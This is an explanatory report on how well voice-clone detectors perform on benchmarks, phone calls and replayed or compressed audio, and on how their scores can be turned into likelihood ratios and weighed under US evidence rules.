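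Lopsided results like these may mean that the detector cannot separate the two kinds of speech, or that it separates them fairly well but has its threshold in the wrong place. Podonos leaves out the equal error rate because a customer who doesn't know the right answers cannot find the threshold that produces it. That makes sense for buyers, but a forensic laboratory could set its own threshold using known recordings, and the published figures don't show whether Hive's or Reality Defender's scores would then be useful.

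### How results reach the list

Podonos ran all the downloadable detectors itself except pellav2. According to Selvarajan and colleagues, it also ran three commercial detectors: Resemble DETECT-3B Omni, Hive and Reality Defender. It no longer runs commercial detectors. Instead, a vendor downloads the clips, runs its own detector and sends Podonos the verdicts to score. Under rules introduced in October, a vendor may submit once a month and sees its result before deciding whether to publish it.

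Every commercial score above 98.05% comes from a file that the vendor supplied, and the procedure does not prove that the product on sale would give the same verdicts. Vendors that do badly can also stay off the list, so the published scores probably make the industry as a whole look more accurate than it is. Hive and Reality Defender could not stay off the list. Their October figures are identical to those Podonos published in May, so they describe the services as they were then, while some competitors have since entered newer models.

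Keeping the labels private gives limited protection because all the real clips come from three public collections. A vendor could match clips against those collections and work out most of the labels without a detector, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Even without such matching, developers may have trained their detectors on the same collections, which would make these real voices easier to recognise as real. Resemble AI also makes Chatterbox, one of the generators in the test, so it can produce unlimited Chatterbox clips for training.

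A police laboratory can avoid most of these doubts by testing the exact version of the product it intends to use, with recordings whose origin the laboratory knows but the vendor does not.

### Why most downloadable detectors failed

Nine of the 11 downloadable systems scored between 47.63% and 62.89%; guessing would score about 50%. One labeled every clip as synthetic and so scored exactly 50%. Three others labeled more than 90% of the synthetic clips as real.

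In May, Podonos's explanation was that the training data was old. All four open detectors in that first release were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose synthetic voices predate ElevenLabs and the other cloning programs in the test. A detector trained to recognize the flaws of older generators has little to detect when newer ones no longer produce those flaws.

Age cannot be the whole explanation, because the newer detectors Podonos added in June also performed poorly. Two trained on ASVspoof 5 scored 56.83% and 47.63%, and one trained on a mix of data from 2024 scored 55.55%. Shortcuts may be part of the cause, since a detector that relies on silences fails when they differ from those in its training data. Badly placed thresholds may also contribute, especially for the detectors that labelled nearly every clip the same way.

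The gap between commercial and open detectors seems to depend more on how recent and varied the training data is than on any secret method. Anyone can download pellav2, and it scored higher than Pindrop, Hive and Reality Defender. The designs of the lower-scoring open detectors are probably not to blame either. A version of RawNet2 trained on ASVspoof 2019 scored 50.66% on the Podonos test, but RawNet2 scored 71.1% on DFBench (2025), another leaderboard with 4,524 clips in the same six formats. A detector that combines the AASIST classifier with a pretrained network scored 89.0% on DFBench. The comparison is loose, because neither site specifies whether the two tests use the same audio and DFBench does not list the training data. An investigator who downloads a well-known academic detector may still get verdicts no more accurate than chance.

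### Results across many collections

A single test set can favour some detectors by chance. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, therefore set up a leaderboard that compares detectors on 14 public test sets. They began with 12 open detectors and three commercial ones, and 11 of the open ones had learned from ASVspoof 2019. The equal error rates of three detectors on four of the sets show what happens outside familiar data:

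| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild (clips of public figures) | CodecFake (neural codecs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (open) | 0.82% | 35.53% | 43.00% | 51.05% |
| XLSR+SLS (open) | 0.23% | 18.76% | 7.45% | 33.43% |
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.39% | 9.92% | 1.26% | 0.86% |

All three detectors are nearly perfect on ASVspoof 2019. On CodecFake, AASIST does no better than chance. XLSR+SLS, which uses a large pretrained network, does better but still gets a third of the CodecFake clips wrong.

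The leaderboard summarises the 14 results as an average equal error rate, which allows a different threshold for each test set, and a pooled rate, which combines all the recordings and uses one threshold. When Speech DF Arena's organisers revised Whispeak's results, its average rate barely changed, from 3.05% to 3.17%, but its pooled rate rose from 3.00% to 8.06%. Whispeak's scores still separated real from synthetic speech well within each set, but the best threshold differed between sets. The pooled rate is closer to police work, where a recording arrives from an unknown source and nobody can choose a threshold to suit it.

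Scores on the leaderboard have since improved considerably. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, report a pooled rate of 1.454%, which they attribute mainly to varied training data and deliberate distortion of the training recordings. *Deepfake Detection results* (2026), an August web page from the vendor Modulate, gives the company's own detector a pooled rate and an average rate of 1.1% and ranks it first. The accuracy table in *Teffic-Audio* supports Modulate's average but implies a pooled rate of about 1.6%, which would put Teffic-Audio ahead on that measure. Both Modulate and the Teffic-Audio team have an interest in how their detectors rank.

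The newer scores also depend less on how well a detector handles unfamiliar recordings. Most of the early open detectors were trained on one collection and tested on 13 others. Lin and colleagues trained their detector on data from the same collections as most of the 14 test sets, so its training data probably included similar recordings. It also did well on unfamiliar material, with error rates of about 1.3% on In-the-Wild and 0.3% on SONAR, neither of which is among the collections they list. But a detector trained this way needs new examples whenever generators change.

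### From test clips to a real voicemail

A high score on the Podonos test is good evidence that a detector can tell the output of about two dozen current generators from clean English read aloud. Few recordings in fraud cases resemble clean, read speech. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, criticise test sets with too little variety of real speech, because they cannot be used to measure how often a detector would flag everyday speech. Neural Defend's false positive rate of 0.1% was measured on people reading prepared sentences and books, so it may not apply to a voicemail from a frightened teenager in a moving car.

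*DeepFense* reports severe biases by speaker gender, language and audio quality, even among detectors with high overall accuracy. A laboratory in Kolkata therefore could not assume that a detector tested on English would perform as well on Bengali.

The synthetic half of the Podonos test is also narrow. Podonos compared each clip with the text typed into the generator, which suggests that all the clips are text-to-speech. A criminal on a live call may instead use voice conversion. Each clip is entirely synthetic, so the test does not measure how well detectors catch a few replaced words in a genuine recording. Podonos has released telephone versions of the clips, but no results for them had appeared by the October release.

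Neural Defend's technical report, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), lists short partial edits and recordings replayed through a loudspeaker among the hardest conditions for the company's detector. It advises users to set thresholds using recordings from the devices, platforms and languages they deal with, and to have a person review any decision with serious consequences.

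## How detectors perform on telephone calls and altered recordings

In most detector tests, clips go almost straight from the generator to the detector. In a fraud case, the voice has usually passed through a phone call or a messaging application first, which removes some of the flaws that detectors rely on. It also adds flaws to real speech, which can lead a detector to classify a genuine caller as synthetic.

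### What a call does to the sound

Older telephone networks carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the energy in sounds such as "s" and "f" lies above that range, as do many traces of synthesis. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) cites earlier research that found high frequencies the most useful for telling real speech from fake. Many mobile and internet calls now carry a wider band, but a single old link on the route limits the whole call to the narrower one.

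The phone also compresses the speech, and internet calls lose packets, each holding a few hundredths of a second of sound. A fraudster who plays the clone through a loudspeaker, instead of feeding it into the call electronically, adds the effects of the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. According to *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compression can remove flaws at high frequencies, while echo and background sound can obscure the fine timing of speech.

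| Step | Effect on the sound | Traces of synthesis it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow band | Removes the lowest and highest frequencies | Flaws above about 3,400 Hz |
| Compression | Discards detail that listeners barely notice | Fine flaws, especially at high frequencies |
| Lost packets | Leave short gaps, which software may fill with a guess | Any flaw in the missing stretch |
| Loudspeaker playback | Weakens high frequencies and adds echo | High-frequency flaws and unnatural timing |
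| Background noise | Covers quiet sounds | Flaws in pauses and soft consonants |
| Re-recording or forwarding | Usually compresses the sound again | Some of what survived the earlier steps |

### Role-played fraud calls

*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports what is probably the closest published test to a real fraud call. Eighty people in various countries role-played honest and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, partly from scripts and partly improvised. For the fraudulent calls, they chose their own text-to-speech programs, ten in all, and either fed the audio directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. The calls yielded 1,143 segments of real speech, 295 of directly injected synthetic speech and 825 of synthetic speech from a loudspeaker. The training data included none of these segments.

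The researchers trained three detectors, each on four different mixes of data. The basic mix combined public collections with raw output from cloning programs. The other three added one or both of two further sets: about 70,000 clips that the researchers had sent through actual phone calls from two smartphones, and real speech that they had passed through vocoders and neural codecs to imitate the last stage of a generator.

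Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of the real segments. With all the training data, the best detector overall caught an average of 88.2% of the injected clones and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, across six lengths of speech from 2 to 15 seconds. Because it missed nearly a quarter of the loudspeaker clones, a verdict of "real" on such a call is weak evidence that a person was speaking.

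For the role-played calls, adding clips from actual phone calls to the training data generally helped more than adding the vocoder and codec material. It also mattered more than the size of the detector. A detector with 3.55 million adjustable values detected 89.4% of the injected clones, slightly more than the overall winner, which has about 318 million, but it did worse on loudspeaker playback.

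Delgado and colleagues report that their methods improved accuracy by 39% on laboratory collections and 57% on the role-played calls. These figures appear to be relative reductions in missed fakes. On the pooled laboratory clips, for instance, the best detector's miss rate fell 39%, from 25.2% to 15.3%.

All the fraudulent calls used text-to-speech, so the test didn't measure how well the detector catches a criminal who speaks through a voice converter. The 1% threshold also seems to have been set using the scores of these same calls. Police with one recording from an unknown phone can't set a threshold that way, and the detector might flag more or fewer than 1% of real callers on that phone.

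### The narrow band is only part of the problem

To find out which measurements of speech survive a call, Sukhdeve and colleagues extracted 36 of them from each recording, including pitch, loudness, formants and the energy in various frequency bands. They trained simple classifiers on uncompressed speech from ASVspoof 2019, then tested them on 181,566 recordings from its 2021 successor, divided equally among seven transmission conditions. They also retrained AASIST, one of the open neural detectors, for comparison. The equal error rates were:

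| Transmission | AASIST | All 36 features | Four first-formant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| G.722, wide band | 26.0% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Opus, wide band | 36.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| G.711 A-law, narrow band | 23.9% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| G.711 μ-law, narrow band | 24.5% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| GSM, older mobile standard | 35.8% | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| Public telephone network | 46.7% | 31.1% | 21.6% |

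The narrow frequency band of telephone speech does not by itself explain the failures of the detector AASIST. Both versions of G.711, a standard telephone codec, limit speech to that band, yet they raised AASIST's error rate by less than one percentage point. Opus, which kept the wide band, raised the rate by 13 points. Transmission through the public telephone network left AASIST barely better than guessing.

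AASIST's error rate was already 23.7% without any transmission, compared with 1.73% on the 2019 test. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute the rise to unfamiliar generators, but this is doubtful because most generators in the 2019 test were also absent from the training data. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than AASIST's absolute error rates.

The four first-formant features (average frequency, width, variability and ratio to the second formant) gave much steadier results. In the training data, the average frequency was 666 Hz for real speech and 553 Hz for synthetic speech. An examiner could explain such a measurement to a court, which is hard to do with a neural detector's score. But their error rate, above 20%, is far too high for the features to decide a case alone. The generators are also several years old, and newer ones may reproduce the first formant better.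 The steadier results could also come partly from how the formant software behaves on degraded sound.

Light file compression reduces detectors' accuracy much less than a phone call does. On DFBench, the leading detector's accuracy stayed between 94.7% and 98.1% across six file formats. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested heavier compression with MP3, AAC and Opus. One large detector's equal error rate on a standard dataset was 1.01% without compression and 1.06% at 96 kilobits per second, but 35.67% at 12 kilobits per second.

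Telephone transmission can also damage the traces that identify which generator produced a voice. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*.

### Playback through a loudspeaker

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues played synthetic speech in six languages and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Re-recording raised the equal error rate of the best of six open detectors from 4.7% to 18.2%.

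Detection was worse on a larger Chinese collection. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, generated speech with 22 text-to-speech programs, played it through nine loudspeakers and recorded it on eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses, 10 to 50 centimetres away. Each loudspeaker weakened the sound above 4,000 Hz differently. A downloadable detector from the AntiDeepfake family flagged only 55.43% of the test recordings, all of which were synthetic.

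He and colleagues then trained their own detector partly on such recordings. It caught 96.95% of clips from unfamiliar generators, 83.00% of clips from unfamiliar devices, and 73.75% when both were unfamiliar. Police seldom know which loudspeaker a fraudster used, so the last figure is the most relevant to them.

The researchers trained a separate version of their detector on EchoFake, an English collection. Its equal error rate on EchoFake's test of unfamiliar conditions was 3.05%, with replayed recordings of real people counted as attacks. This makes sense for a bank, because a criminal could play back a customer's recorded voice to get into an account. Police need to know whether the voice is synthetic, so the same rule would be wrong for a genuine voicemail that a victim recorded by holding a second phone to the loudspeaker. This version was much less reliable at separating replayed real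 speech from replayed synthetic speech.

Fraudsters can also alter a clone to evade detection. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) cites an earlier attack, tuned to a particular detector, that raised the equal error rate on real-world recordings from 11.0% to 37.2%.

### Progress since 2024

Open detectors did much worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, than on the academic collections of the time. This was an early sign that laboratory scores did not carry over to ordinary recordings. Yan, Zhao and Wang (2025) found a similar weakness in *VoiceWukong*. They altered English and Chinese clones from 34 programs in 38 ways and tested 12 detectors. The best had an equal error rate of 13.50%, and all the others exceeded 20%.

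The best detectors have since become much better at handling altered recordings. The 2026 RADAR competition tested entrants on 102,726 recordings, about half of them synthetic. Its organisers, Luong and colleagues, altered them with random combinations of compression, echo, music, noise, short dropouts and other processing. An older open detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an equal error rate of 42.6%, while the top four teams had rates between 5.10% and 9.05%. The teams could train on any public data that did not overlap with the development set, and the organisers have not yet established which of the teams' choices mattered most.

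The winning error rate of 5.10% does not measure performance on telephone calls, because each clip had only a 10% chance of going through the telephone-band filter (300–3,400 Hz) and software simulated all the processing. About two-fifths of the synthetic clips used stock voices from commercial services rather than clones of particular people. One team's error rate rose from 1.27% in the English development round to 5.67% in the final one.

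Some clones are hard to detect even before a call alters them. Jin and colleagues tested detection on cloned speech, two-thirds of which came from scam scripts. The median equal error rate was above 20% for half of the cloning programs. The researchers describe no telephone processing in this test. They measured how compression affected the clones' sound quality, but not whether it made the clones harder to detect.

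In early November 2026, there was still no common test of commercial detectors on phone audio, and Podonos had not yet published results for its telephone clips.

### Real speech that looks synthetic

A neural codec can make real speech look synthetic because its decoder rebuilds the sound in the same way as the last stage of many generators. A genuine voice message sent through an application that uses such a codec therefore carries traces that a detector may have learned to associate with fakes. Conventional codecs still dominate ordinary telephone networks, but developers have designed neural ones, such as Google's Lyra, for weak connections.

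In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether codecs make real speech look fake and whether they make fake speech look real, because an overall error rate can't distinguish the two effects. They first compared compressed real speech with untouched synthetic speech, then untouched real speech with compressed synthetic speech. At low data rates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made real speech look more synthetic. X-Codec mainly hid the traces of synthesis in fake speech.

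The damage depends on the data rate and the detector. With DAC at an extremely low 0.5 kilobits per second, the equal error rate was 63.47% for AASIST, worse than guessing, and 25.74% for RawNet2. Kim and colleagues trained a modified version of DAC to preserve the evidence that detectors need, which reduced the error rates to 13.66% and 13.20%, respectively. The modified version would help only if the makers of calling applications adopted it.

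Abdullah and colleagues tested seven detectors with seven neural codecs. The worst affected were generally the three trained on data that included real speech passed through a neural codec and labeled "fake". Developers use such speech as a convenient substitute for the output of codec-based generators. The large detector with an error rate of 1.01% on uncompressed speech had an average error rate of 51.2% across the neural codecs. The study reports only equal error rates, not how many real recordings the detectors flagged, but the results from DAC and EnCodec suggest that false alarms were probably part of the failure.

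Codec traces cause false alarms on real messages, but they also help to catch clones, so a detector trained to ignore them can do worse on some fakes. Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector to treat a recording and its compressed copy alike. Its average error rate on compressed speech was 12.77%, compared with 28.67% for the seven existing detectors. But on a collection of fakes from codec-based generators, its error rate was 31.28%, compared with 3.67% for the large detector that compression affected so badly.

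Evidence about noise suppression is less direct. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) processed real audiobook speech with Sidon, a program that restores poor speech recordings and may rebuild speech more thoroughly than a phone's noise suppression does. A leading open detector that they had trained further accepted only 11.8% of the restored recordings as real. It accepted about 88% after they added examples of restored speech to its training. A simpler classifier had accepted 78.8% without any such examples, so not all detectors failed this way.

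Other studies found that processing a recording can either hinder or help detection. In a test with *AUDDT*, a toolkit for running a detector on many collections of recordings, a widely used detector often mistook harmless speech enhancement for a sign of fakery. Adjusting loudness can also cause false alarms. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, an effect that quietens loud sounds and raises background noise led detectors to flag about 8% to 12% of real recordings as fake, while the share of missed fakes stayed fairly stable. By contrast, Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, improved detection by cleaning noisy and MP3-compressed clips with Adobe's speech enhancer before testing them.

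To check whether a phone or application makes a detector flag real voices as synthetic, an examiner can record several known people through the same phone model and application used for the disputed message, then run the detector on those recordings. If it flags many of them, its result for the disputed message is weak evidence that the voice is synthetic.

### Short clips, other languages and partial edits

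A voicemail that says only "Mum, it's me, call me back" may be too short for some detectors to score. In the June results from Podonos, Corsound AI's detector scored only 3,875 of the 4,524 clips because it rejects short ones. Delgado and colleagues discarded anything with less than half a second of speech and reported a single average for clips of 2 to 15 seconds, so their figures don't show how much less reliable a verdict is on a 2-second clip than on a 15-second one.

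Language is another source of error. The detector in the *AUDDT* test performed much worse on languages that were missing from its training data. The RADAR recordings covered English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, but Luong and colleagues have so far published only a combined error rate, so a detector could score well overall and still do poorly on Singapore English. A detector trained on English replay recordings did much worse when He and colleagues tested it on the six-language collection. The generators and devices also differed, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to language.

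Partly synthetic recordings are hard to detect because most detectors give a single score to the whole clip. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues replaced part of the speech in each recording with a version in which software had changed the voice quality, for example by making it breathier. Their detector, trained to recognise such processing, had an equal error rate below 0.2% when the processing covered the whole recording. The rate rose to about 28% when it covered half, about 43% when it covered a quarter, and about 47%, close to guessing, when it covered a tenth.

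These edits kept the original speaker and words, so the figures are not error rates for cloned speech pasted into a recording. They do show that a short altered passage can easily go undetected when the whole recording gets a single score. Scoring short segments separately may help, but the detector then has very little speech to judge in each one.

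## From a detector's score to evidence in court

Some detectors give their result as a percentage. A detective who sees "97% fake" may wrongly tell a court that this means there is a 97% chance the recording is fake. The detector analyses only the sound, but that chance also depends on the rest of the case, such as whether the supposed caller was on a plane at the time.

Forensic scientists separate the detector's contribution from everything else by working with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that a voice is synthetic are the same as a probability of 75%. The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the detector's result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them:

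posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the voice is synthetic, divided by its probability if the voice is real. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the voice is synthetic, one below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

A detector's percentage may already include prior odds from its training data. The ASVspoof 2019 training set has about 8.8 synthetic recordings for every real one. If a detector trained on it gave percentages that were perfectly accurate for that mixture, a score of 97% would mean odds of about 32 to 1. Dividing by 8.8 to remove the effect of the mixture leaves a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. A disputed recording that was equally likely to be real or synthetic before the test would then have a 79% probability of being synthetic, and one with a prior probability of 1 in 100 would have a probability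 of less than 4%. Many developers correct for the mixture during training, and raw percentages are often inaccurate even for the training mixture, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio from the displayed percentage alone.

### A worked example

A plain verdict of "fake" or "real" is easier to convert into a likelihood ratio, because published error rates are enough. The ratio for a "fake" verdict is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, divided by the share of real ones that it flags. In the October results from Podonos, Pindrop's detector caught 96.3% of the synthetic clips and flagged 6.2% of the real ones, which gives a ratio of about 15.5. Reality Defender's caught 96.4% but flagged 53.7% of the real clips it scored, so its ratio is about 1.8. Hive's caught 69.5% and flagged 2.4%, for a ratio of about 29.

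| Detector | Ratio for a "fake" verdict | Probability of a synthetic voice after "fake", prior odds even | The same, prior odds 1 to 99 | How many times more probable a "real" verdict is for real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pindrop | 15.5 | 94% | 14% | 25 |
| Hive | 29 | 97% | 23% | 3.2 |
| Reality Defender | 1.8 | 64% | 1.8% | 13 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these ratios. A "fake" verdict from Hive is stronger evidence than one from Pindrop, even though Hive's accuracy was 83.5% and Pindrop's was 95%.

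The prior odds matter at least as much as the choice of detector. In a case like the one in Kolkata, where the real Ajoy denied making the call, a clone may be quite likely before any test, although a human mimic remains possible. A clone is much less likely at the outset when a party to a lawsuit calls an ordinary business recording a deepfake without supporting evidence.

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the examiner supplies the ratio but does not set those odds. The court decides how high the ratio must be, given the prior odds and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a genuine recording is ten times as bad as wrongly accepting a fake. With even prior odds, the court would need a ratio above 10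 to reject the recording as fake. With prior odds of 1 to 99 that it is fake, the court would need a ratio above 990.

### How large a ratio a test can support

Even if a detector caught every fake and flagged none of the 2,262 real clips in the Podonos test, the result wouldn't support a ratio above about 750. Dividing the hit rate by the measured false positive rate of zero would give an infinite ratio, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.13% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the real clips, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. The limit is roughly the number of real recordings divided by 3.

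No detector in the published selection was quite that good. The top-ranked detector, Neural Defend's, made three mistakes. If all three were false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.34%, which supports a ratio of about 290. This calculation treats every clip as independent, but the genuine clips come from about a thousand speakers, some of whom recorded many clips. A detector that misjudges one clip from a speaker is likely to misjudge others from the same speaker, so the ratio the test can support is lower than 290.

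ENFSI, the European network of forensic laboratories, published a guideline in 2015 that puts such ratios into words:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one explanation over the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

(Negroni and colleagues use "moderately strong" for 1,000 to 10,000, one step below the guideline's wording.) On the guideline's scale, a "fake" verdict from Pindrop or Hive is moderate support, and one from Reality Defender falls just short of "weak". A test the size of Podonos's could not justify rating any verdict above "moderately strong". These terms describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the recording is fake. If the prior odds of a fake are 1 to 99, "moderate support" from Pindrop's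 detector still leaves the recording probably real.

### Turning a score into a ratio

A detector's verdict loses information, because a score just above the threshold and a score far above it both become "fake". Calibration uses the score instead. The examiner collects scores for recordings known to be real and recordings known to be synthetic, then works out how much more often the disputed recording's score occurs among the synthetic recordings than among the real ones.

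One method that Negroni and colleagues used assumes that the scores for synthetic and real speech each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. An invented detector might have scores that average 0.8 for synthetic speech and 0.2 for real speech. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the curves overlap heavily and a score of 0.97 has a likelihood ratio of about 3. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the same score has a ratio of about 1,150. The larger figure depends on the assumed shape of the curves far from their centres, so an examiner would need thousands of recordings known to be real or synthetic to defend it.

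Negroni and colleagues applied calibration to five small detectors, which they call experts. Each looks for one flaw:

- jumps in pitch
- an over-smoothed spectrum, which makes speech sound muffled
- unnatural phase, meaning the way the sound's component waves line up in time
- irregular energy
- narrow tones that don't belong to the voice

Each of the five expert models was trained on real recordings and on copies to which software had added one flaw, so that the flaw was the only difference the model could learn. Each model's score was then calibrated into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the five results can be summed into a single figure. Zero is neutral, and positive values favour synthesis.

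The averages for real speech and for two of the generators in ASVspoof 2019 show how the sum works:

| Expert | Real speech | Generator with the Vocaine vocoder | Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Over-smoothing | −0.10 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Phase | −0.39 | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| Energy | −0.49 | 1.25 | −0.28 |
| Tones | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Sum | −1.07 | 2.59 | −0.48 |
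| Equivalent ratio | 0.34 | 13 | 0.62 |

An examiner could tell a court that most of the evidence that a typical Vocaine clip is synthetic comes from its phase and energy. Most detectors don't provide this much detail. A typical WaveRNN clip has few of the five flaws, and its ratio slightly favours real speech.

The addition is valid only if the experts' findings are independent, meaning that one expert's result does not help predict another's among synthetic recordings or, separately, among real ones. If two experts respond to the same flaw and each gives a ratio of 10, the sum implies a ratio of 100 when the true ratio is nearer 10. In the newer ASVspoof 5 collection, the tone and energy experts reacted to some of the same generators, so the assumption is at best approximate. The same problem arises when an examiner runs two commercial detectors. If Pindrop's and Hive's both returned "fake",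 multiplying their ratios would give about 450, but distortion from a phone could mislead both in the same way.

Calibration also depends on known recordings that resemble the disputed one. Negroni and colleagues tried four sets of calibration recordings and measured the quality of the resulting ratios with an error score that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that always reports a ratio of 1. Only one set brought the score below 1, to 0.638. That set pooled synthetic clips from several generators in the same collection as the test. Using more than fifty clips per generator made little difference.

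They then tested the experts on newer collections with the same calibration. The average sum for synthetic speech, 0.94 on ASVspoof 2019, fell to zero on ASVspoof 5 and to −0.43 on SpoofCeleb, which contains speech recorded outside the studio. A typical synthetic clip in SpoofCeleb therefore counted as slight evidence of a real voice. Real clips there had an even lower average, −1.20, so the experts still tended to rank synthetic speech above real speech, but their ratios no longer correctly measured the strength of the evidence.

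A ratio can also be persuasive only because of a quirk in the dataset. To demonstrate this, the researchers added a sixth expert that measured only the lengths of silences, a known quirk of ASVspoof 2019. It gave the WaveRNN clips an average ratio of almost 10 and cut the whole system's equal error rate from 19.76% to about 12%, but its evidence would be worthless in a fraud case.

Even at 12%, the error rate is much higher than that of ordinary detectors, and Negroni and colleagues call their work preliminary. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss of accuracy. Its system gives one calibrated score and shows the component scores behind it. It had an equal error rate of 8.43%, compared with 6.71% for a conventional detector on the same recordings.

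### Why the ratios may not apply to a phone call

The ratios of 15.5, 29 and 1.8 come from clean English speech, mostly read aloud. Phone audio can lower the hit rate and raise the false positive rate, and both changes reduce the ratio for a "fake" verdict.

The role-played fraud calls that Delgado and colleagues collected are a closer match. Their best detector flagged 1% of real speech and 76.3% of clones played through a loudspeaker, so a flag was about 76 times more probable for a clone than for real speech. But they apparently chose the threshold using those same calls. If the detector flagged 5% of real callers on a victim's phone, the ratio would fall to about 15, and at 20% it would be less than 4. Even at the 1% threshold, a "real" result would be only about four times more probable for a real caller than for a loudspeaker clone.

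An examiner can measure the false positive rate on the phone and application in question, but a handful of recordings can't support a high likelihood ratio. If ten people record themselves and the detector flags none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, which limits the ratio to about 4. Supporting a ratio of 100 takes about 300 real speakers with no false positives, and a ratio of 1,000 takes about 3,000. The examiner must also test clones from several generators through the same phone and application, because these can change the detector's hit rate too.

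The report to the court should list every detector the examiner ran. If five detectors each flag 6.2% of real recordings as fake, and their errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine recording. A party who shows the court only that result makes weak evidence look much stronger than it is.

### What American courts require

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party calling an expert in US federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, gives judges factors for assessing reliability. *86% fake*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, says they include whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate and its acceptance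 in the field. The firm thinks AI tools don't always meet that standard.

The closest precedents involve software that interprets DNA samples and reports a likelihood ratio. Two federal appeals courts applied the *Daubert* factors to such software in *United States v. Gissantaner* and *United States v. Anderson*, as Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* describes. The Puerto Rico examiners offered no error rate, but a voice detector with a published benchmark score has one. The detector may still fail the last part of Rule 702, because an error rate for clean speech does not show that it works on a compressed phone call.

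Some state courts use the older *Frye* test, which requires that specialists generally accept the method. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a trial judge relied on it to exclude AI-enhanced video. There is no well-known American ruling on whether a voice-clone detector's output passes either test.

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert witness relies on a detector. It is less clear what applies when a detective who only ran the detector presents its output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, sets out a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the May 2026 version, AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The party offering it would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system works, but in exceptional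 circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft's explanatory note lists points for judges to consider, and commercial voice detectors would struggle with several of them:

- **Representative training data.** Vendors rarely publish what they trained on.
- **Validation in conditions similar to the case.** Podonos had published no results for its telephone clips by its October release.
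- **Independent evaluation.** Most of the top commercial scores come from verdicts that the vendors produced themselves.
- **Records and reproducible output.** A service that changes its model every few months may be unable to repeat an old result.
- **Information for the other side.** The opposing party should learn how and why the process works, about as much as it would learn from a human expert.

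Under the note, judges would usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show through validation studies that the error rate is low. The admissibility of most neural detectors' output would therefore depend on validation.

Rule 707 is still a proposal. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and in May the advisory committee rewrote the rule but did not recommend it. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting, sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project by early November.

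### When someone calls a real recording fake

A person caught on a genuine recording can now claim that it is a clone. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a dispute over the settlement of harassment claims, Burnley said someone had used AI to "clone" his voice in an audio file. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia rejected the claim in March 2026, relying on two sworn declarations that the recording was what it purported to be, according to eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026). EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) adds that the court saw no unfairness in authenticating the June 2024 recording in February 2026.

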